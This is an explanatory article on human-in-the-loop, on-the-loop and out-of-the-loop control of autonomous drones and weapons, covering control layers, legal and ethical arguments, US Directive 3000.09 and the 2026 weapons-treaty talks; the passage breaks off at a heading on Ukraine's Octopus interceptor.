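# Human-on-the-loop control of autonomous drones: decision speed, intent and limits

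## What human-on-the-loop control is

In human-on-the-loop control, a machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop or correct it. Most writing on the subject concerns military drones, but the same arrangement is used in missile defence, driver assistance and robot warehouses, where machines act faster or in larger numbers than people can approve. It lies between human-in-the-loop control, where the machine cannot take an action until a person approves it, and human-out-of-the-loop control, where no one can intervene during the operation.

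A drone under human-on-the-loop control acts without waiting for approval, but its operator can cancel the action. For example, a drone might search twenty square kilometres of hill country for a lost walker, carrying a medical kit to drop, or in a war for a rocket launcher, carrying a missile. When its camera software marks a likely match, a drone with a human in the loop sends the operator a picture and circles until the operator approves. If the operator is busy or the radio link fails, it releases nothing. With a human on the loop, the drone reports the match, starts its run and releases the kit or missile unless the operator cancels. With a human out of the loop, it does the same, but nobody can cancel because the link is off or the run is over before a picture could arrive. The aircraft and its software can be identical in all three cases, but the operator's inaction prevents a release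 only when a human is in the loop.

A supervisor on the loop can intervene only during the intervention window, the time between when a person could first notice a wrong action and when it can no longer be stopped. If the drone reports a target match twenty seconds before weapon release, the window is twenty seconds at most.

### Where the terms come from

The phrase "in the loop" is much older than armed drones. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) cites a survey of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA in 1965. Pedelty sorted control systems into only two categories, those with a human in the loop and those without.

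An early official use of "on the loop" is in the US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), which used "man on the loop" to describe supervisory control. The Air Force predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop", which meant "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". The loop was the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), fighter pilot John Boyd's model of combat decisions. The Air Force expected that by 2047 technology could shorten that cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds.

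By itself, the famous sentence provides only for monitoring. Two paragraphs later, the Air Force wrote that programming would be "based on human intent" and that people would be able to override the system or change its level of autonomy instantly, in mid-mission. Between the two passages, it said that machines could make lethal decisions only after political and military leaders had settled the legal and ethical questions. These ideas do not fit together perfectly, because nobody can override a decision inside a cycle of nanoseconds, only the course of a mission made up of many such cycles. The Air Force replaced the plan with *RPA Vector* in February 2014.

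The three-part division reached a wider public through *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic that argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In the report, robots with a human in the loop select targets and deliver force "only with a human command"; those with a human on the loop do so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions"; and those with a human out of the loop do so "without any human input or interaction". The report quotes the Air Force's prediction accurately, but its own definition of "on the loop" is stricter because it requires that the operator be able to override the robot.

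Human Rights Watch added a qualification that later users of the three labels often drop. Its "fully autonomous weapons" include any with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the weapon is in effect out of the loop. The worry has a concrete source in the C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The report quotes the military writer P. W. Singer, according to whom the operator had half a second in which to veto the gun. (Human Rights Watch classed the C-RAM itself as automatic, a step short of autonomous.)

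The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for human-on-the-loop weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, found that the term "loop" does not appear in Defense Department policy, although officials use it all the time. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told a Senate committee that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance".

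The terms are used even more loosely outside the military. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish three lineages of "human in the loop". In aviation the person is there to prevent harm, in the weapons debate to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback that a model learns from. A student who labels photographs for a training set and an officer who authorises a missile launch can therefore both be called a "human in the loop".

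### The layers of drone control

A drone in flight takes thousands of actions a minute, and the debate over human approval concerns only some of them. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes control of a drone as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next handles navigation, including waypoints, arrival times and no-fly zones. The outermost manages the mission and the payload, which is the sensors and anything else the drone carries. A separate loop, which the operator checks only now and then, runs alongside these and monitors the health of the system.

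It helps to split the outermost loop, "mission and payload", in two. It includes both choosing which valley to search next, where a mistake wastes some fuel, and releasing a missile, where a mistake may kill someone. The time scales here are rough.

| Layer | On the search drone | Typical time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | Adjusting motor speeds to stay level in a gust | Thousandths to hundredths of a second |
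| Navigation | Flying to the next waypoint, around a mast | Tenths of a second to minutes |
| Task choice | Picking the next valley, or going back for a second look | Seconds to minutes |
| Consequential action | Dropping the kit or firing the missile | Minutes on a rescue, under a second in some missile defence |

In the bottom layer, the controller that governs how fast the aircraft rotates runs 800 times a second by default on PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, according to slides by Grob and Bresciani. The equivalent controller on Bitcraze's Crazyflie, a small research drone, runs 500 times a second. The next loop out governs tilt and is typically about ten times slower, according to Bell's *Control Loops*, a guide to flight software, though the Crazyflie runs both at the same rate. The velocity and position loops are outside those, and each loop sets the target for the one inside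 it. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show that some flight modes bypass the position loop, so a pilot can take over the outer part of the control while the software handles the inner part.

A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see. In that time, the PX4 controller makes 200 corrections. A supervisor therefore physically cannot approve each correction at this layer, or usefully veto any one of them.

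Speed was only one reason people gave up the lower layers of control. Cummings and colleagues point out that flying by hand leaves little attention for navigation or the mission. When operators attended to the wrong loop, the results were serious, including numerous crashes of the Predator, an American military drone. An autopilot freed them to plan and to study the pictures. There was also little to dispute, because everyone agrees what level flight is, a failure to achieve it shows within seconds, and the person who chose the destination still got what they had asked for. But navigation becomes a consequential action when a route takes a drone over a crowd or across a border, and people can't then be as relaxed about leaving it to an autopilot.

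Assessing 2007 technology, Cummings and colleagues considered the outermost loop different because it required judgement and abstract reasoning that automation generally could not supply. Automation has since moved into this loop too, so the argument is now about task choice and consequential action. The upper layers can also operate quickly. Germany's Mantis guns, which defend bases against rockets, can fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target, according to Human Rights Watch. The hardest cases are those where the gravest decisions have to be made at close to autopilot speed.

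### Causes and corrections

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long called approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception". Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and a person must agree before it proceeds, while under management by exception it proceeds unless a person objects in time. A well-known scale of increasing automation places these at levels five and six. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the two differ in kind, not just in degree.

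Their distinction is causal. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without them. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, but they can prevent, modify or override it, or change the process itself. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. The search drone's operator is in the loop if the missile cannot fly without them, and on the loop if it would fly by default but they could intervene.

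Suppose an operator watches the screen, sees nothing wrong and lets the drone proceed. The operator was in the loop if the drone needed a click to proceed, however routine the clicking had become, and on the loop if it did not. An operator on the loop made no causal difference on that occasion, but Baum and Laux do not regard such watching as idle, because the operator would have corrected a bad output. They also make clear that an operator's causal position does not guarantee good oversight. Someone who approves every request without thinking, for example, is in the loop but oversees nothing.

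DiNapoli objects that the labels depend on which process one has in mind. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. He would replace the labels with meaningful human control, the standard that people must have enough understanding, time and authority to determine what a system does and answer for it. Baum and Laux agree that the labels depend on the process, but they think the labels still work if each one is applied to a named action. The same car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, choose its own route subject to the driver's override, and brake in an emergency before the driver could act. Calling a whole drone "human-on-the-loop" is therefore shorthand that often misleads.

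Correction from outside the process takes three forms in their scheme. In the familiar live form, which they call synchronous, a person at a screen can step in before the output takes effect. The correction counts as live however long the person takes, even if a drone stores its matches and acts on them only after an evening review in which someone can strike any of them out.

Asynchronous correction, made after the fact, affects only later decisions. For example, an analyst might review the day's flights, find that the software mistook sheep for people, and change a setting for the next day. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed a real case outside aviation. Eight university tutors spent a term reviewing logs of an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students and giving feedback on its behaviour. The lecturer wanted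 to check the quality of the feedback first and used it to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered. This arrangement is tolerable for a study aid, but changing a drone's settings the next day cannot affect a missile it has already fired.

The remaining form is correction in advance, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory. A person shapes what the system may do without watching it, by setting constraints and limits on its authority before it operates. For example, a driver has no time to veto emergency braking, but car makers can let the driver adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

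Setting intent and guardrails is a form of human-on-the-loop control. Intent states the result wanted, its purpose, its priorities and its constraints, and leaves the method to whoever carries it out. A guardrail is a limit on place, time, target, speed or type of action that the system enforces whatever plan its software produces. The rescue drone's orders might be to find the walker before dark and to search the streams first, because injured people tend to head for water. Its guardrails might keep it inside the search boundary and limit it to one drop. Intent and guardrails meet Baum and Laux's three conditions for correction in advance. They govern a process already in service, they concern a particular deployment, and people can revise them after seeing how the drone behaved. The last condition matters most. If the manufacturer permanently fixes a speed limit in the motor controller,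 that limit is ordinary design and not a correction by the people who fly the drone.

The term "on the loop" fits setting a drone's goal less neatly than setting its limits. A drone without a mission stays on the ground, so whoever assigns the mission is a necessary cause of the flight. That person is in the loop for the choice of mission, much as Baum and Laux treat a driver who must enter the destination as in the loop for that choice. The same person is then on the loop, in advance, for each action the drone takes in response to what it finds.

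People also disagree about the name. Once the drone is out of radio contact, nobody can intervene during the operation, so by the older usage the human is out of the loop. Among the opinions DiNapoli collects, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop, whereas the jurist James Baker holds that a human is always in it, because someone wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. It is clearer to keep "on the loop" for live supervision and to call the other arrangement control in advance. A drone can have both a live supervisor and guardrails set beforehand.

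Baum and Laux suggest that control in advance may still work where machines act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for anyone to react. They infer this from their scheme and cite no trial to support it.

### The three positions

Some people think a person should approve each serious action despite the delay. Others would let the machine act while a supervisor watches and can veto its actions. A third group would have people set the goals and enforced limits beforehand and leave individual actions to the machine.

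The three camps disagree largely about facts. The case for approval depends on how much time human review takes and whether a mission can spare it. A veto is worth little unless one person can keep track of all the machines in their charge and notice an error in time to stop it. Control in advance needs a machine that can carry out what a person meant, including in situations the person did not foresee, and limits that hold when it cannot. The camps also disagree about who answers for a death when no one approved the action that caused it, and that disagreement is over principle as well as evidence.

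## The case for a person approving each serious action

Most of the argument for human approval comes from supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. They include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions; Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups; and roughly a hundred governments. The two organisations want a person to choose the target whenever a weapon attacks people, but would let machines attack some objects on their own within strict limits, which is less than the slogan "keep a human in the loop" suggests.

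The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The weapon strikes whatever matches a stored "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of tank. Weapons with a human on the loop fall under this definition, because a supervisor who can cancel an attack has not chosen its target. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and any whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. It would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present. It would also limit their area of operation, duration and number of strikes, and require a supervisor who can stop them where feasible.

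Under such a ban, a person would have to direct or approve every strike on people. Stop Killer Robots would similarly prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and would restrict the others, as A News reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

The ICRC's definition does not cover autonomy in navigation, or in locking on to a target that a person has already picked. Some drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, for example, have software that takes over for the final approach, according to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Guardian report. If the operator chose the target, such a drone still has a human in the loop for the decision that matters.

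### Judging a target in advance

The legal argument starts from the fact that the law of armed conflict protects people according to what they are doing at the time, so a person's status can change "within seconds". It protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look, to a sensor, much like one about to shoulder a rifle and fire. Even the white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as surrender while the United States and Canada treat it as an offer to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base is a lawful target if he is taking them to the enemy, but not if he is stealing for his own gain.

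Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements before knowing who will set it off, where or when. The ICRC concludes that the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it is active. That is manageable when the target is an enemy submarine, which stays a military target and does not sound much like a merchant ship. It is much harder when the targets are utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed, because fleeing civilians drive the same trucks. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Swarms of weapons that could not recognise surrender might leave no survivors, which the law forbids as denial of quarter.

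Requiring a person to approve each strike removes much of this difficulty, because that person looks at a particular target shortly before the attack. The target's status can still change after approval. If a drone takes forty seconds to reach a soldier after the operator clicks, the soldier can surrender after thirty. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once they learn that the target is protected, which supports giving operators a way to abort a strike as well as approve it. The ICRC also holds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions by themselves, which counts against relying on advance control alone.

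Supporters of new weapons often reply that machines will be more precise and so more humane. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC answers that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought civilians widespread devastation. That is a fair point about how armies use precision, but it doesn't show that software is worse than a frightened young soldier at recognising surrender. The ICRC says that only humans can reliably assess such context, but it offers no trial comparing humans with machines. If machines improve at this, this part of the case will weaken. Better software would not affect the ICRC's other argument, that legal duties fall on human beings, who must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand that judgement to a machine.

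### Failures outside test conditions

A machine can pass every test and then fail in conditions nobody tested. This is more likely in war than in peacetime work, because an enemy is trying to create such conditions. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals, decoys and unforeseen interactions with other weapons as possible causes of failure. It worries most about weapons that go on learning after launch, and about swarms, in which many simple machines can behave together in ways that none of them does alone. A commander can predict what such a swarm will do only in terms of probabilities. If nobody can predict or explain a weapon's output, the ICRC compares using it to "blind firing".

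An approval step helps when the operator can see the mistake. If the software marks a school bus as a rocket launcher but sends a clear picture, the operator can refuse. Approval helps much less when the enemy has deceived the sensor in a way that would also fool a person, or when the only information besides the picture is the machine's own confidence score. For the worst cases, the ICRC proposes banning the weapon.

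### Conscience and escalation

Many people would object to a machine that kills people on its own even if it never made a mistake. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director of international law, calls machines targeting people a moral line that nobody should cross, according to Qubit. The ICRC's president has asked in a speech whether we should tolerate a world in which "life and death decisions are reduced to machine calculations" (excerpted in *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre).

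It is less clear than the slogan implies what the machine decides. In its legal paper, the ICRC itself insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The moral objection must then be that nobody judged whether each particular person should die. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a valley has decided that some people there may be killed, but the weapon's sensors determine which ones.

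Stated that way, the objection also seems to cover the crew of a tank, who die too when a machine selects their vehicle. The ICRC would still allow such attacks. Its distinction reflects legal risk, because a tank remains a military target in a way that a person does not, and precedent, because states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The distinction is sensible for a treaty, but people who hold the moral view without compromise will find it too lenient.

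One argument for requiring approval is that the delay gives people a chance to stop an escalation. Suppose two countries fly armed drones along a disputed border, and one drone mistakes a flare for a missile launch. If both sides' drones return fire automatically, they may exchange several rounds before anyone in either capital knows what happened. If each shot needs approval, an officer can wait or telephone the other side. The ICRC names escalation as a danger but doesn't develop the point. The argument is weaker when a government fears losing its weapons before anyone can approve their use, because that government has a reason to strike first.

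The stakes are highest with nuclear weapons. In 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of the systems that command them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the text, although this does not necessarily mean they support automated launch.

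### Approval for civil drones

The argument from unpredictable failure applies fully to civil drones. A delivery or rescue drone can meet glare, smoke or a type of power line that its makers never tested, and a person watching the picture may notice the problem. The argument from context also applies, but the judgment is simpler. Someone may need to check that the field is empty at the moment of a drop, without having to determine the legal status of the people below.

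The moral and escalation arguments concern force, so they apply to police drones but have little bearing on a drone carrying bandages. In a *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC warned that autonomous weapons built to attack people would risk spreading to law enforcement. Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. This test is stricter than the one soldiers face in battle, and it depends even more on the circumstances at the time.

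In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose giving civil machines less authority as the risk rises. A machine could handle routine tasks alone, make proposals under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support a human decision when the risk is high, as with a surgical robot. Under such a scheme, the search drone might drop its medical kit without approval on an empty hillside but need approval beside a busy road.

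Requiring approval makes inaction the default, which is safer for an armed drone than for a rescue drone. The law favours inaction when an attacker is unsure of a target, because Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to presume in case of doubt that a person is a civilian. With a rescue drone, the walker may die if the operator fails to answer. The case for approval is therefore weaker when the person at risk from delay is the one the drone was sent to help.

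### A minimum decision time

An approval means little if the person has no time to think, so some advocates would require a delay before the machine attacks. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposes at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Its author, Jacqueline Viteznik, imagines a naval officer whose screen shows a fast attack craft closing on her ships, with a confidence score of 94 per cent. The officer only has time to read the score, not to consider whether the radio signal behind it comes from the vessel in the picture.

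Viteznik criticizes the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons for requiring "appropriate levels" of human judgement without saying what counts as judgement. She wants Congress to set a minimum pause, which commanders could lengthen where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous.

Five seconds lies between her lower and upper bounds. She takes the lower bound from studies of drivers taking back control of an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not build even a minimal understanding of the situation. Their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds, after which extra time added less. For the upper bound she cites research on combat identification, in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made people noticeably worse at telling friend from foe.

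The evidence supports a minimum review time better than it supports setting that minimum at five seconds. A driver looks up at a familiar kind of scene, whereas the naval officer must compare several sources of intelligence, which probably takes longer. The ten-second finding concerns stale data, not time spent thinking, so it does not show that a ten-second review would do harm. Viteznik also cites the Patriot missile battery that shot down a Tornado, an allied jet, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operator had less than ten seconds from detection to impact, and Viteznik accepts that a five-second rule might not have saved the aircraft.

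The proposal sets a five-second pause but leaves open whether the weapon fires if the officer does not respond, so the pause alone does not put her in the loop. If the weapon holds fire until she agrees, she is in the loop and has at least five seconds to think. If it fires when the five seconds run out, she is on the loop and has five seconds to intervene.

A rule about time could, however, apply to systems that a treaty on autonomous weapons might miss. Viteznik describes a dispute that surfaced in March 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. She sees it as an argument about who decides the guardrails for AI in lethal settings. Anthropic's model was reportedly already part of the Maven Smart System and being used to generate targets in Iran. Software that only suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC's legal paper does not cover it. People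 may approve every strike on those targets, even if they do so hastily.

### The opponent who will not wait

One objection is that an enemy may not wait for human approval. If China or Russia fields weapons that fire at machine speed, a force that waits five seconds for a person to approve each shot could lose before the first approval. Viteznik concedes that the delay would then be a disadvantage.

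Her main reply is to exempt cases where a delay of seconds would decide the outcome. The rule would not apply to systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, or to guns that shoot down mortar rounds. These systems target projectiles, whose flight time limits how long there is to respond. Commanders could also waive the rule when operations required it. She adds that US forces already tolerate slow data links, and that fast systems such as the Navy's Aegis still leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene.

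The exemption for incoming munitions is convincing. The point about existing delays is less so, because a force that already loses four seconds to a poor link will not welcome losing five more. The waiver is the biggest concession, since commanders would have the strongest reason to use it in the fast, confused fights where mistakes are likely. The reply is weakest when two armed machines have found each other and strongest when the attacker chooses the moment, because a drone watching a parked launcher or a building can usually wait five seconds, or even fifty, without losing anything.

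The law requires only feasible precautions, meaning those that are practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations, so a ship's crew need not wait while a missile approaches. But the ICRC adds that attackers cannot use the speed of their chosen weapon as an excuse. If they could feasibly have used a slower one that let a person intervene, the law may require them to use it.

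Treaty supporters' broader answer is to bind the opponent as well. The ICRC acknowledges how hard this is once armies own a weapon. It blames the survival of anti-personnel mines on military powers that will not give them up before their adversaries do. Its preferred model is the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed before anyone had fielded the weapons. The opportunity to do the same for autonomous weapons is closing, and governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to take it.

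### The 2026 review conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Its parties hold a review conference every five years and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. States used procedure to delay earlier meetings, sometimes by refusing to confirm the rules, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

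Supporters of a treaty arrived with two advantages. The convention's expert group, which had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement, had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and where no state has a veto, had approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. A News quoted an ICRC statement that described the resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an agreement. Support had been similar in 2023, when 164 states backed the first General Assembly resolution on the subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).

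Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted states to complete the negotiations within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Swissinfo reported that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban (reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

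Russia, the United States and Israel raised most of the objections, mainly because they did not want a binding result, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). Diplomats said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting. By the same account, China and Iran were willing to support a new protocol or at least open to one.

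The talks ran overnight and ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties agreed on a softer verb, which English-language reports give as "elaborate" or "develop". The expert group now has two years to produce an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

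This goes further than the group's previous mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that binding rules remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

Even a binding version might not require a person to approve each attack on people. The expert group's July draft called for human judgement and control, but the ICRC objected that it did not ban weapons that target people and had dropped an earlier clause limiting autonomous weapons to attacking only objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked states to restore that clause and to prohibit weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. Russia and the United States would have to agree to both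 changes.

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty among willing states outside the convention, as governments did for cluster munitions in 2008. No single country could veto it, but the countries that stayed out would probably include those whose fast weapons worry the others.

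## The case for a supervisor who can veto

For some tasks, a trained supervisor with a working stop control may be enough protection, and requiring approval may cause more deaths than it prevents. The best example is defence against incoming drones and missiles. Russia's faster attack drones can cut Ukrainian gun crews' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). An opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief argues that in a saturation attack, which tries to overwhelm a defence with numbers, approving every intercept can lead to more military and civilian casualties than letting a supervised system fire under rules set beforehand.

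Suppose thirty drones reach a city within a minute. An operator who needs five seconds to judge each one can judge only twelve. If the guns need approval, they never fire at the other eighteen. If the guns fire unless the operator vetoes, the operator still judges only twelve, but the guns also fire at the other eighteen. A veto therefore changes only what happens to the contacts that nobody had time to judge.

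Whether that is an improvement depends on what those contacts are. Suppose each drone that gets through kills one person on average, one contact in a thousand is an airliner with 200 people aboard, and every shot hits. Without any human review, firing at a thousand contacts would kill 200 people, while holding fire would lead to 999 deaths. If one contact in a hundred were an airliner, firing would kill 2,000 people and holding fire would lead to 990 deaths. The case for a veto is therefore strong over a city whose airspace is closed to civil flights and weak beside a working airport. It is also strong for a drone that drops medical kits, because a kit dropped on the wrong hillside does little harm.

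### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The best-known official rules for supervised weapons are in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

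That definition does not require the operator to be able to veto every shot. A gun that fires one wrong burst before its operator switches it off could still qualify, if the damage from that burst was acceptable. The directive also sets no minimum time for the operator to act.

Many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe the directive requires a human in the loop. In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the text, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional. He blames the confusion on two meanings of "loop". A person always authorises a military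 operation, but that person need not approve each shot.

Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that finds its target with image-recognition software, fired where communications have failed. Nobody can overrule it after launch. He considers the human judgement sufficient because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched the missile. The directive therefore does not require a human on the loop either. Anyone who thinks a supervisor must always be able to stop the weapon is asking for more than American policy does. (Nuclear weapons are an exception, because a separate 2022 policy promises a human in the loop for decisions about their use.)

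The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

Supervised weapons are exempt from the review if they defend crewed ships and vehicles, or bases with people in them, against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target only equipment. The exemption is narrow, but Horowitz stresses that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, so a supervised weapon that targeted people would go to the senior officials for review.

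The 2023 revision loosened some of the rules. It extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets, which the analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. In 2012 the Department of Defense had also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from picking new targets if they lost their communications link. The 2023 text drops that sentence, although it still requires designers to make a weapon stop or seek its operator's input if it cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new definition of an autonomous weapon refers to an "operator" instead of a "human operator". That change matters little, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

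### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the Pentagon had not published a revision by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public text. The Pentagon is meanwhile setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

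In July, during the rewrite, Tan (2026) criticised the directive's vocabulary in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level varies with the weapon's surroundings. That is reasonable, but the vagueness makes it hard for an outsider to say when a crew has used too little judgement.

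Tan also asks how tightly bound a "specific target group" must be. He imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes before launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. If they may, a weapon that was exempt from senior review because it counted as semi-autonomous would be choosing targets much as an autonomous one does.

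His other complaint is that the definitions apply to the weapon, whereas AI is increasingly used earlier, to sort intelligence and propose courses of action. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. Even a single weapon can fit more than one category, as the C-RAM gun does depending on its mode, according to the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*. Classifying each mode separately would be more accurate.

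### Ships and bases under attack

Navies have relied on supervised weapons for decades. The US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships at close range, since 1980. Horowitz explains that a sailor normally controls it directly. If more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches the gun to an automatic mode that engages them faster than a person could. American ships have recently used the Phalanx against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

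Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, gives the crew finer control. According to Michael Carey in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), the commander chooses in advance among "doctrines", sets of rules that give the system different amounts of freedom against different expected threats, rather than approving every intercept. The system then acts within the chosen doctrine. A commander might, for instance, let it fire by itself at anything that approaches low and fast from an enemy coast, but require a sailor to approve any shot at an aircraft flying high and slowly. Near a busy air route, the commander might require approval for every shot.

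The same ship can therefore have a human in the loop for one kind of target and on the loop for another at the same time. The crew's most important decision comes before the attack, when they have time to discuss which contacts could be innocent. The veto during the attack is a backstop for cases the rules got wrong. This makes the record of ship defence weaker evidence for vetoes than it appears, because the rules account for some of its success.

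Ships are also an unusually favourable setting. Carey describes a warship as slow-moving and largely defensive, with many people aboard for each machine. Horowitz similarly argues that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well, and he considers a robot tank one of the hardest cases.

Ground-based air defence lies in between. It also shoots at incoming objects, but often near friendly aircraft, and Patriot batteries shot down allied planes in 2003. The operator can also have less time to object. If the operator of a C-RAM gun has only half a second, as P. W. Singer reported, they can't prevent a wrong first burst and can at best prevent a second.

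### Ukraine's Octopus interceptor

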